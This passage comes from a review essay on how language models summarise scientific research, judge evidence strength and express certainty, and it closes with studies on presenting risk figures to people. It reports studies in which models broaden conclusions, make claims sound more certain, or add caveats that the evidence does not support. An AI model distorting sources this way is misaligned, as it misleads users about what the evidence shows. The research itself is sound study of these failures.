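LLaMA 3.3 did worst, broadening the conclusions of 73 of the 80 abstracts that had limited ones. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their conclusions were.

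Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude, and roughly doubled their odds across models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. The request may also have led to longer summaries, which had more chances to include the single broad sentence needed for a summary to count as broad.

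They also compared three of the models with doctors who summarise new research for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. On the same 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the doctors' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The doctors' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. These doctors are probably more careful than most people who write about research, so the gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with press releases.

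The newest of these models date from early 2025, and their successors may not behave the same way. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch informally tried the study's three prompts on the study's own paper, with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same broadening, though this was a test on only one document. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials. The prompts forbade the models to add information, but claims that went beyond the trial data were still the most serious problem, with an average score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Only one person did the scoring, on 51 items, and the category covers more than broadened conclusions.

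### How people and models read generic statements

"Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could mean that statins do so for some people, most people or everyone. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how different readers interpret generic sentences like this. They wrote 18 research conclusions in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate them on five-point scales.

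Readers thought the generics applied to more people than the past-tense versions (by 0.36 points on average) or the hedged versions (by 0.30). Laypeople read the generics more broadly than psychologists (by 0.32 points) or biomedical researchers (by 0.48) did. A researcher may therefore write a generic for colleagues who mentally add the limits, but if an assistant copies it word for word, a lay user may take it as a broader claim than the researcher intended.

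The researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 separate chats each. Compared with laypeople, both models rated the generics as applying more broadly (by 0.25 and 0.53 points) and as much more credible (by 1.05 and 0.69 points). These ratings are consistent with the earlier finding that models often write too many generics, but don't show it themselves. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time.

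Some of the 18 conclusions may well hold for most people, so a broad reading isn't always a mistake. But the ratings suggest that an assistant can limit a claim without making it less believable. Readers found the past-tense versions slightly more credible than the generics (by 0.05 points) and the hedged versions less credible (by 0.14). Many complained about "might" in particular, and one wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

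### Changes in expressed certainty

A model can keep a claim's scope and still make it sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines *certainty distortion* as the share of rewritten texts that express a different level of certainty from the original. In one example, a radiology report gives chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but a paraphrase by the model Qwen3 attributes the space to the disease.

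To measure distortion on a large scale, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge which of two texts sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original. They checked its judgments against those of 129 people on 240 pairs. The model's judgments correlated with the average human judgment at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. People agreed with one another only weakly, so this is a fairly easy standard to meet, and some of the measured distortion may be noise. But noise would probably increase and decrease certainty about equally often, so a consistent lean towards certainty is harder to attribute to it.

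Five models paraphrased or rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Average distortion ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49.4% for LLaMA 3.3. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Exceptions included LLaMA 3.3, which lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the radiology reports.

Distortion was highest when the models rewrote findings as news, reaching about 75% for two of them. Real news reports of the same findings had a rate of 23.9%, though journalists work with other information and aims, so the comparison is only rough. Belem and colleagues also gave the news task to larger models:

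| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving how certain the findings were. Not every model tended to exaggerate, since GPT-5.4 understated the certainty of findings about twice as often as it overstated it.

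Whole abstracts are closer to what an assistant usually summarises. When the five original models worked on 500 of them, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The models distorted claims less often here, but leaned much more towards certainty when they did. The researchers have not yet checked this version of their measure against human judgments.

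Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A user may well read text that has been rewritten several times, for example if an assistant summarises a news story that another model wrote from a press release.

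### What instructions can fix

Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original certainty. Together, these reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the explicit instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. But about 40% of the rewrites still differed from the original, so balancing the errors overall does little to help a user who reads only one answer.

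Changing a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, doesn't look like a dependable remedy either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero increased the distortion of certainty, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results could be right.

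### Abstracts that already claim too much

A faithful summary of an overstated text will still mislead. Models often have access only to a paper's abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, asked GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

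An assistant that reads only abstracts may therefore never see the more cautious version. The evidence is limited because one model rated all three sections in a single pass and every journal had the same publisher. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, arguing that how models interpret the text is what matters here.

Abstracts may also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This is consistent with models removing hedges as they help researchers write, but other changes in the field could also explain the drop. If models are the cause, they may be removing caveats twice, first when they help write a paper and again when they summarise it.

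### Models that add caveats

Some recent models have the opposite problem and add caveats that the source doesn't support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the text the model had received. In paragraphs that analysed results, the original authors had 0.04 of these per 100 words and GPT-6 Astra had 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, which the other models almost never did. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro added very few qualifications.

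The number of unsupported qualifications the models added depended heavily on the request. They added none when asked only for polishing, some when asked for scientific accuracy, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

Many of the retractions were improvements. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Both classed 18 of the changes as retractions, and both judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 that three models added, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

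Redundant caveats can still affect readers. In a small test, four other PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's revisions and rated how certain the authors seemed. The average was 4.35 out of 5 for polished paragraphs and 3.38 for those that addressed a reviewer's concerns. If this effect is widespread, unnecessary caveats could lead people to give good evidence too little weight. AI reviewers gave lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed only the added qualifications, so a developer who relies on such reviewers to judge answers could end up encouraging these qualifications.

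In these experiments, models revised papers, and they might behave differently when summarising a paper for a user. But the experiments show that a model told to be careful can write caveats that have little to do with the evidence.

### Which omissions change what a reader should believe

Any summary must leave something out, and Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee count too many of these omissions as errors. Their study measures whether a summary stays close to the original's wording, not whether the evidence supports the broader claim. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means, as researchers do in their discussion sections.

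Much of this is right. Peters and Chin-Yee say that broad statements can be justified, and that they did not judge whether the evidence supported them. If a drug has worked in many large trials, "the drug works" may be the best summary of any one of them. The comparison with discussion sections is less convincing, since Thelwall found that authors often state their main result more cautiously there than in the abstract.

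Leaving out a detail matters if the detail would change how far the reader's belief should move. Sample size often does, because a significant result from 20 people per group is much weaker evidence of a small effect than one from 800. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the effect exists should end up about 67% confident after the smaller study and about 95% after the larger one. Leaving out the name of the clinic usually makes no difference.

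Whether a detail matters depends on the question. The trial's four-week length has little bearing on whether people slept better during those weeks, but it matters a great deal to a user worried about their liver. An assistant usually knows the user's question, which gives it an advantage over someone writing a summary for everybody.

Claims of safety need particular care. Suppose none of the 20 people who took the supplement had a liver injury. That should lower the user's belief in H, the higher injury rate, only from 5% to about 4.9%. If the assistant shortens this to "the trial found it safe", the user may stop worrying even though the trial provided almost no evidence of safety.

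When an assistant summarises uncertain research, it should give the reason for the doubt, not just keep the word "may". "The supplement may be safe" is compatible with almost any amount of evidence, so the user still has to guess how much there is. Giving the reason often makes the hedge unnecessary. The assistant could write: "In one four-week trial of 40 adults, those who took the supplement slept somewhat better than those who took a placebo. The trial was far too small and short to show whether it can harm the liver." If the user then asks for a shorter version, the assistant should return to the study rather than just trim its own answer, because each rewrite could lose an important caveat.

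## Whether models can judge how strong evidence is, and say so

An assistant can give the reason for a doubt only if it can judge how strong the evidence is. It needs to tell strong evidence from weak, revise an estimate by the right amount, and put the result into words accurately. A model may do some of these well but not others. For example, it might correctly raise the probability of H, the higher injury rate, from 5% to 34%, but then tell the user that the supplement is "probably dangerous", which implies a probability above 50%.

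Researchers have mostly tested these abilities on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can study the internal workings of these models as well as their answers, but many of them are small and weaker than the assistants most people use. The few results for recent commercial models are noticeably better.

### Telling strong evidence from weak

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on short medical claims. He collected 20,611 claims from public sources and graded the evidence for each on a four-level scale from high to very low. When asked to grade a claim, the typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from picking grades at random. Including eight graded examples in the prompt did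 not help, and the models' grades had almost no correlation with the correct ones.

Tayebi Arasteh then looked for the grades in the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. He fitted a simple formula to predict a claim's grade from this activity and tested it on 3,093 claims he had not used for fitting. The median AUROC was 71.8, where guessing would score 50 and a perfect formula 100. AUROC is the percentage of random pairs, each with one claim that has a certain grade and one that does not, in which the formula rates the first claim as more likely to have that grade. Here it is averaged over the four grades.

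The paper also reports that the formula graded 47% of claims correctly, 25 percentage points more than the models did when asked. That comparison makes the formula look better than it is, because 48.5% of the test claims were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored higher. The AUROC is stronger evidence that the internal activity carries some information about the grades.

The formula seems to have relied mainly on which words went with which grade in this collection, so its scores don't show that the models can tell strong evidence from weak and simply fail to say so. A program that only counted words and fragments of words scored 78.9, higher than the formula did with any of the 22 models, and adding the internal activity to the word counts didn't improve the result for any of them. The smallest model gave the best internal signal, which would be odd if the signal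 reflected an understanding of evidence. When Tayebi Arasteh fitted the formula to claims from two grading systems and tested it on a third, the score fell to 52.0, which is close to guessing. On medical topics that he had left out of the fitting, it fell to 58.0.

The models' own grades may also be weaker evidence against them than they seem. About 96% of the graded claims reported the result of a single trial, and the reference grades for those claims came from an automatic score for the trial's risk of bias, which Tayebi Arasteh divided into three bands. The models saw the finding but not how the trial was run, and a sentence saying that a drug reduced pain doesn't show whether the trial was well designed. Experts might have done badly too, but none took the test. An assistant that has found a study can usually read at least its abstract. The result is still a good reason not to let a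 model grade a claim from its wording alone.

### How many observations an answer is worth

Testing whether a model revises its estimates correctly is easier with coins than with medical claims, because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer for coins. Saying that a model has beliefs about a coin is at least a useful shorthand, because Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single degree of belief, inferred from a highly capable model's outputs, helps predict how it will respond to new prompts.

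Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Future* that two identical estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and that new observations should then change one more than the other. They call the current estimate the belief's *content*. The belief's *weight* is the number of new observations it is worth, in line with Griffin and Tversky's distinction between strength and weight. For an ideal reasoner, the weight is the amount of evidence.

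To measure it, they gave a model some tosses of a coin, added m new tosses, and asked for an estimate. They repeated this with different proportions of heads among the old tosses and among the new ones. Let a be how strongly the final estimate follows the old proportion, and S how strongly it follows the new one. Then:

**w = m × a / S**

Suppose an ideal reasoner has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more. A uniform prior counts as two further tosses, so the total is 82. The old proportion gets a share of a = 64/82 and the new one a share of S = 16/82. The formula gives w = 16 × 64/16 = 64, which correctly matches the number of old tosses.

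Li and colleagues presented the 64 old tosses either as a full list of heads and tails or as a summary giving the two totals. They also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or as the chance of heads on the next toss. None of this should matter, and every entry in the table should be 64:

| Model | Listed (next 100) | Summarised (next 100) | Listed (next toss) | Summarised (next toss) |
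|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The first five are open-weight models. Across all nine models the researchers tested, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 when listed and of 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

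Errors of this size matter when new evidence arrives. If 32 of the 64 old tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are, the estimate should rise from 50% to 55%. A reasoner who counted the old tosses as 9 would go to 65%, and one who counted them as 151 would stop at 52%. All of them, including a reasoner who counted correctly, would have said 50% before the new tosses, so checking a model's current estimate can't reveal the error.

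The three commercial models did much better, although their prompts were arranged slightly differently. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to correct throughout. GPT-6 Sol gave about the right weight to tosses that were listed but too little to tosses that were summarised. Li and colleagues switched off the reasoning that GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon can do before answering. It can't be switched off in Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned briefly on nearly every prompt.

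### Why writing out the counts helps

When Li and colleagues let three of the open-weight models (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B) reason before answering, the models gave the tosses a weight much closer to their true number. In almost every case, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether the prompt had listed or summarised them, compared with 16 to 107 when the same models answered directly.

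The researchers suggest that these models don't keep a running count of the evidence behind an estimate, but work out the evidence again from the text each time they answer. How much they recover depends on how the text presents it, and written totals are easy to use. In one test, the researchers hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later stages of Llama-3.1-8B's processing. The weight of the record fell to 29% of its earlier value, even though the model had processed the remaining tosses with the hidden ones in view.

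Models can miscount, however. The three reasoning models gave the correct proportion 94% to 99% of the time with summarised tosses, but only 64% to 79% of the time with listed tosses. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Errors this small do little harm, and a developer can spot them in the reasoning. The models also wrote over twice as much reasoning for a list as for a summary.

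The findings affect assistants that compress long conversations into notes. An assistant that has read reports from 64 users of a sleep supplement should save the number of users along with the result. But that may not be enough, because several models gave far too much or too little weight to a summary with the correct totals. The assistant also has to calculate with the totals when new reports arrive.

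### Evidence that comes without a count

Many pieces of evidence don't come as a count. In another version of the coin task, the prompt reported a source's claim about the chance of heads and how often that source had been right before. No single weight for the claim is correct, because a sensible reasoner would rely on a trustworthy source until the tosses contradicted it, and then drop its claim. But the weights varied widely between models. The six models that the researchers ran on their own machines gave the claim the weight of anywhere from 4 to 288 tosses, and Llama-3.1-8B did not revise it at all when asked about the next 100 tosses. The three commercial models gave it the weight of about one or two tosses.

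Reasoning narrowed the range to between 3 and 9 tosses in the three models that tried it, but their methods differed. Qwen3.8-27B usually ignored the source and used only the new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right. Qwen3.5-122B often averaged the source's figure with the tosses, weighting them by the source's past accuracy. The user's story of liver failure is closer to this version of the task than to a list of tosses, since what it shows depends on who told it and why.

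In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested how models respond to claims from an unnamed speaker in everyday situations. We might infer from wet ground and open umbrellas that it has rained, then become less sure when we learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. In the experiment, models read a description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In separate conversations, they made the estimate after reading an additional sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduced this sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

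In all 15 set-ups, which covered both small and recent commercial models, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The words "someone said that" reduced the movement in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points:

| Model | Movement when stated as learned | Movement when someone said it | Moved the wrong way (learned) | Moved the wrong way (someone said) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
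| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 points | 19.9 points | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 22.0 points | 18.9 points | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| gemini-3.8-flash (high effort) | 28.3 points | 24.2 points | 5.0% | 7.9% |

Jhang doesn't say how large the changes should have been, because the sentences come with a correct direction of change but no correct probability. If a false report would give the models no information, then under Jeffrey's rule the discount implies that these three models treated an anonymous speaker as about 79% to 86% reliable, which seems reasonable for ordinary remarks about a scene.

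But simple discounting does not explain everything. It should shrink a change without reversing it, whereas more of the estimates moved the wrong way when the information was hearsay. It should also shrink changes equally in both directions, but in gpt-6.1-sol, hearsay reduced the effect of sentences that supported the statement from 25.9 points to 23.3, and the effect of sentences that counted against it from 24.7 to 16.5. The other two models in the table showed the same pattern more weakly. Jhang noticed these differences only after seeing the results, so they need a separate test.

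The way Jhang asked for an estimate also mattered, especially for small models. When models had to give five possible probabilities with a weight for each, the average movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3 in OLMo-2-7B and from 18.6 to 10.7 in Qwen3-8B. It fell by only 2.5 points in gpt-6.1-sol and did not clearly change in claude-sonnet-5.5. Small models were also generally less stable. When Jhang asked the same question twice, Qwen3-8B's two answers differed by 9.6 points on average, and gpt-6.1-sol's by 2.3.

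### Too much, too little and unevenly

No single correction would fix how models revise their estimates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models over-reacted to new data when choosing which experiments to run. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's internal estimates changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later on. Training every model to react less to new evidence would make Llama's later estimates worse.

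Models can also react unevenly to good and bad news. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models successive records from patients in intensive care. The models responded more strongly when a patient's breathing got worse than when it improved by a matching amount. With moderate or strong evidence, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much room each estimate had to move. Prompting did not restore reliable updating. If this happens in ordinary conversations, a user who reports symptoms over several days could receive a risk estimate that rises more when symptoms worsen than it falls when they improve.

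Showing a model its previous judgment did not solve the problem. When this changed the model's next estimate, it more often made the estimate less accurate than more accurate. An assistant that carries earlier conclusions through a conversation might therefore do better to reexamine the evidence each time.

### Base-rate neglect in models

On textbook problems, the better models mostly avoid neglecting base rates, even though people often neglect them and models learn from what people write. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models ten questions from psychology that reveal errors in people's beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave mostly rational answers. These models are now old, and their successors are far more capable.

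Such results probably overstate how well models use base rates in conversation. Psychologists have published the classic problems, such as the cab problem, and their solutions many times, so a model may have learned the answers. The problems also supply the base rate, but a user who asks about a story of liver failure doesn't mention how many people take the supplement, so the assistant has to notice that the number is missing and look for it.

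Results are more mixed in studies with less familiar material, though none cleanly measures base-rate neglect in the strongest current models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a large set of decision problems. Irrelevant details shifted the models' answers by 3 to 8 points on average. This figure combines base-rate problems with three other biases, such as reluctance to abandon something already paid for, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on these problems by 4.4%.

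Social context may also matter. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave two frontier models tasks about professions such as surgery, where the base rates for men and women differ. People can combine such base rates with other evidence much as Bayes' rule requires, but they do so inconsistently, and the paper reports a similar inconsistency in the models.

Zeng and Zhang's experiment also tested more directly how models use a prior. When they raised the earlier estimate of a patient's risk from 10% to 90% and kept the current medical evidence the same, the models' new estimates rose by 26.2 points on average. The researchers count this as a failure, but whether the change is too large depends on the evidence. If the earlier estimate rested on separate and reliable information, the new estimate should have risen by the full 80 points if the current evidence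 had a likelihood ratio of 1, and by about 26 points if the ratio was about 25 or 1/25. If the current record already contained everything behind the earlier estimate, that estimate should have had no effect.

An assistant can face the same problem when a user begins with "I'm 90% sure this supplement is dangerous". If the user's confidence comes entirely from the story they then tell, the assistant should not treat the 90% as a prior and add the story as new evidence, because that would count the story twice.

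### Putting strength into words

A model that has the right numbers still has to describe them. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this step with nine models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. Six were open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial model tested, and it is no longer OpenAI's newest.

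Each model read 100 numbers that represented a forecast of some event, such as a flood or a severe reaction to a drug. Numbers centred on 0.05 meant the event had about a 5% chance of happening, and numbers close together meant the forecast was precise. The model then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers varied the likelihood and the precision separately. They set the precision through a hypothetical sample size of 50 to 950, the number of observations that would justify such a forecast.

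Most models usually chose the same phrase when they were given the same forecast again, and GPT-5.4 always did. The researchers measured calibration by checking whether models used stronger phrases for higher numbers, and they lowered the score of models that left some phrases unused. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and only the two Qwen3 models, at 0.70 and 0.78, scored anywhere near that. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases also matched published expert definitions to within about 8 percentage points on average.

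For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however precise the forecast was. Giving them the likelihood and the hypothetical sample size directly, rather than having them work these out from the 100 numbers, did not help. The problem seems to be that they had not linked sample size to a particular level of certainty in words.

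The scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat. A forecast with a hypothetical sample of 50 has a standard deviation of at most 7 percentage points, so none of the forecasts was very imprecise. There was little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain", yet a model lost marks if it never used the phrase. Sample size is also an imperfect guide to a forecast's spread. A forecast centred on 5% with a sample of 50 has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while one centred on 55% with a sample of 150 has a standard deviation of about 4. The main score required a model to call the second forecast more certain, although its spread is wider. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

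Choosing from a fixed list also differs from writing an answer. In free conversation, a model may explain its uncertainty better than any of the seven phrases could, or leave it out. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. The supplement case fits that description well, and it is where the user most needs the explanation.

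Results from the commercial models suggest that the calculation is becoming the easier part. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 coin tosses nearly the right weight, and GPT-5.4 described likelihoods accurately. It is less clear whether current models can convey how much evidence is behind a figure, because nobody has repeated the phrase test with the newest ones. Until someone does, an assistant should state whether a figure comes from 50 people or 950 instead of relying on words like "somewhat certain".

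## Ways of presenting base rates, sample sizes and stories together

An assistant that has found a base rate, a sample size and a story must decide how to write the numbers, what to put first and how much to say. Researchers have tested many of these choices, mostly on people reading about health. The results support some firm advice about presenting numbers, but much less about presenting them with a story.

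### Natural frequencies

Suppose 1% of the people who attend a screening have a disease. The test detects 90% of the people who have it, but also comes out positive for 9% of those who don't. To find the chance that someone with a positive result is ill, we have to calculate (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09), and few people can see how to set that up. *Natural frequencies* give the same information as counts from a single group:

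- Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill.
- The test detects 9 of those 10.
- It also comes out positive for 89 of the 990 healthy people.

If 98 people test positive and 9 of them are ill, then about 9% of those who test positive are ill. The calculation is easier because the counts already include the base rate. If we rescaled them to "90 in 100 ill people and 9 in 100 healthy people", the reader would have to put the base rate back in.

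Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that we can't judge whether people can reason by Bayes' rule without considering how the information is presented. They found that people solved such problems much more often with natural frequencies. Frequencies also help physicians, who solved four diagnostic problems correctly 46% of the time when given them (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999). *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course that taught 160 gynaecologists to translate percentages into natural frequencies. Before the course, 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant, and afterwards 87% could. The paper concludes that the evidence does not support the claim that people generally fail to reason in a Bayesian way.

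Natural frequencies, which give counts of cases instead of probabilities, help readers without training, but most still answer incorrectly. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined twenty years of experiments and found that people solved 24% of the problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation.

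An assistant can do the calculation itself and use counts to explain the answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a supplement injures 1 user in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. If a user picked at random turns out to have been injured, that chance should rise to 84%. To show why, the assistant can describe 100 such supplements with 100,000 users each. Five of them injure 1 user in 1,000, which makes 500 injured people. The other 95 injure 1 user in 100,000, which makes 95. If we pick one of these 595 injured people at random, the chance that they took one of the five dangerous supplements is 500/595, or 84%.

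The same picture works for a story that someone went looking for. If a journalist finds one injured user of each of the 100 supplements, only five of the stories are about a dangerous supplement, so belief that a given supplement is dangerous should stay at 5%.

### Rates, words and denominators

The Making Numbers Meaningful project is the largest recent review of ways to present health figures and covers experiments published up to 2020. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, say its main lesson is that no format is best for every purpose. For example, a format that helps people calculate may do little to change what they intend to do.

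How an assistant writes a single rate can change how large the risk seems. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that a risk seems larger as "1 in 100" than as "1%" or "10 in 1,000". Of 22 findings, 16 showed this effect. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* also found that risks seemed lowest as percentages and highest in the "1 in x" form. It suggests giving both a percentage and a frequency with a large denominator.

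Ancker and colleagues analysed ratings of how large or worrying a risk seems, so these results don't show which format gives readers the most accurate impression. But "1 in x" also makes it harder for people to tell which of two risks is larger. For rare harms, an assistant could use one large denominator throughout, as in "4 in 100,000 compared with 2 in 100,000".

Using a word instead of the number is usually worse. *Words or numbers* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials and found that common verbal descriptions led readers to overestimate the risk of side effects. Many experiments in this field test the European Commission's official terms, in which "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Other words also change how people see a risk, but not always in the same direction. In 8 of the 10 findings on intentions that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, words had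 a stronger effect than numbers. An assistant that calls liver failure "a rare side effect" to calm the user may therefore alarm them more than the figure would. Models also choose these words poorly, especially when describing how certain a forecast is.

Readers also need to know which group and period a number covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The second version doesn't specify who the 10% are. The COVID-19 study advises against the phrase "your risk" because the statistics describe groups and leave out much that matters about any one person.

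### Absolute and relative risk

Suppose 2 in 100,000 people have a serious liver injury each year, compared with 4 in 100,000 among people who take the supplement. An assistant could say that users have twice the risk (the *relative* difference) or 2 extra injuries per 100,000 people (the *absolute* difference). The risk would also double if the rate went from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100, but there would be a thousand times as many extra injuries.

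*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 100 studies of how people react to comparisons between risks. Relative differences influenced people's intentions and judgments of effectiveness more than pairs of absolute risks did, but a companion review found that people calculated more accurately with absolute risks. A campaign that wants people to act may therefore prefer relative figures, but an assistant should give both absolute rates to help the user's belief match the evidence. The user can still see the relative difference from those rates.

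The relative difference is better for one purpose, estimating the chance that the supplement caused a liver injury a user already has. If the two groups are otherwise alike, that chance is about one half, because 2 of every 4 injured users would have had an injury anyway. It can't be calculated from the absolute difference alone.

### Putting a story beside the figures

Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding anecdotes about a harm to the number makes the risk seem larger. Three of the four findings they summarised showed this. Anecdotes were also one of only three features with moderate or strong evidence of affecting what people do or intend to do.

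A *pictograph* may reduce the influence of anecdotes. It shows a group of small figures, often 100, and colours the ones who have a particular outcome. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, asked prospective jurors and airport travellers to imagine having angina, a heart condition, and to choose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty. Participants read the cure rates of both treatments and anecdotes from imaginary patients. The share of successful anecdotes matched the cure rates for only some participants.

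| How participants received the cure rates | Chose bypass, representative anecdotes | Chose bypass, unrepresentative anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 41% | 20% |
| Pictograph and quiz | 38% | 44% |

Unrepresentative anecdotes halved the share of participants who chose bypass when the statistics appeared only in prose, but made no significant difference when participants also had the pictograph and a quiz about the numbers. A second study tested the two aids separately. The pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%, while the quiz had no effect (27% with it, 28% without). Fagerlin and colleagues therefore credit the pictograph with reducing the anecdotes' influence.

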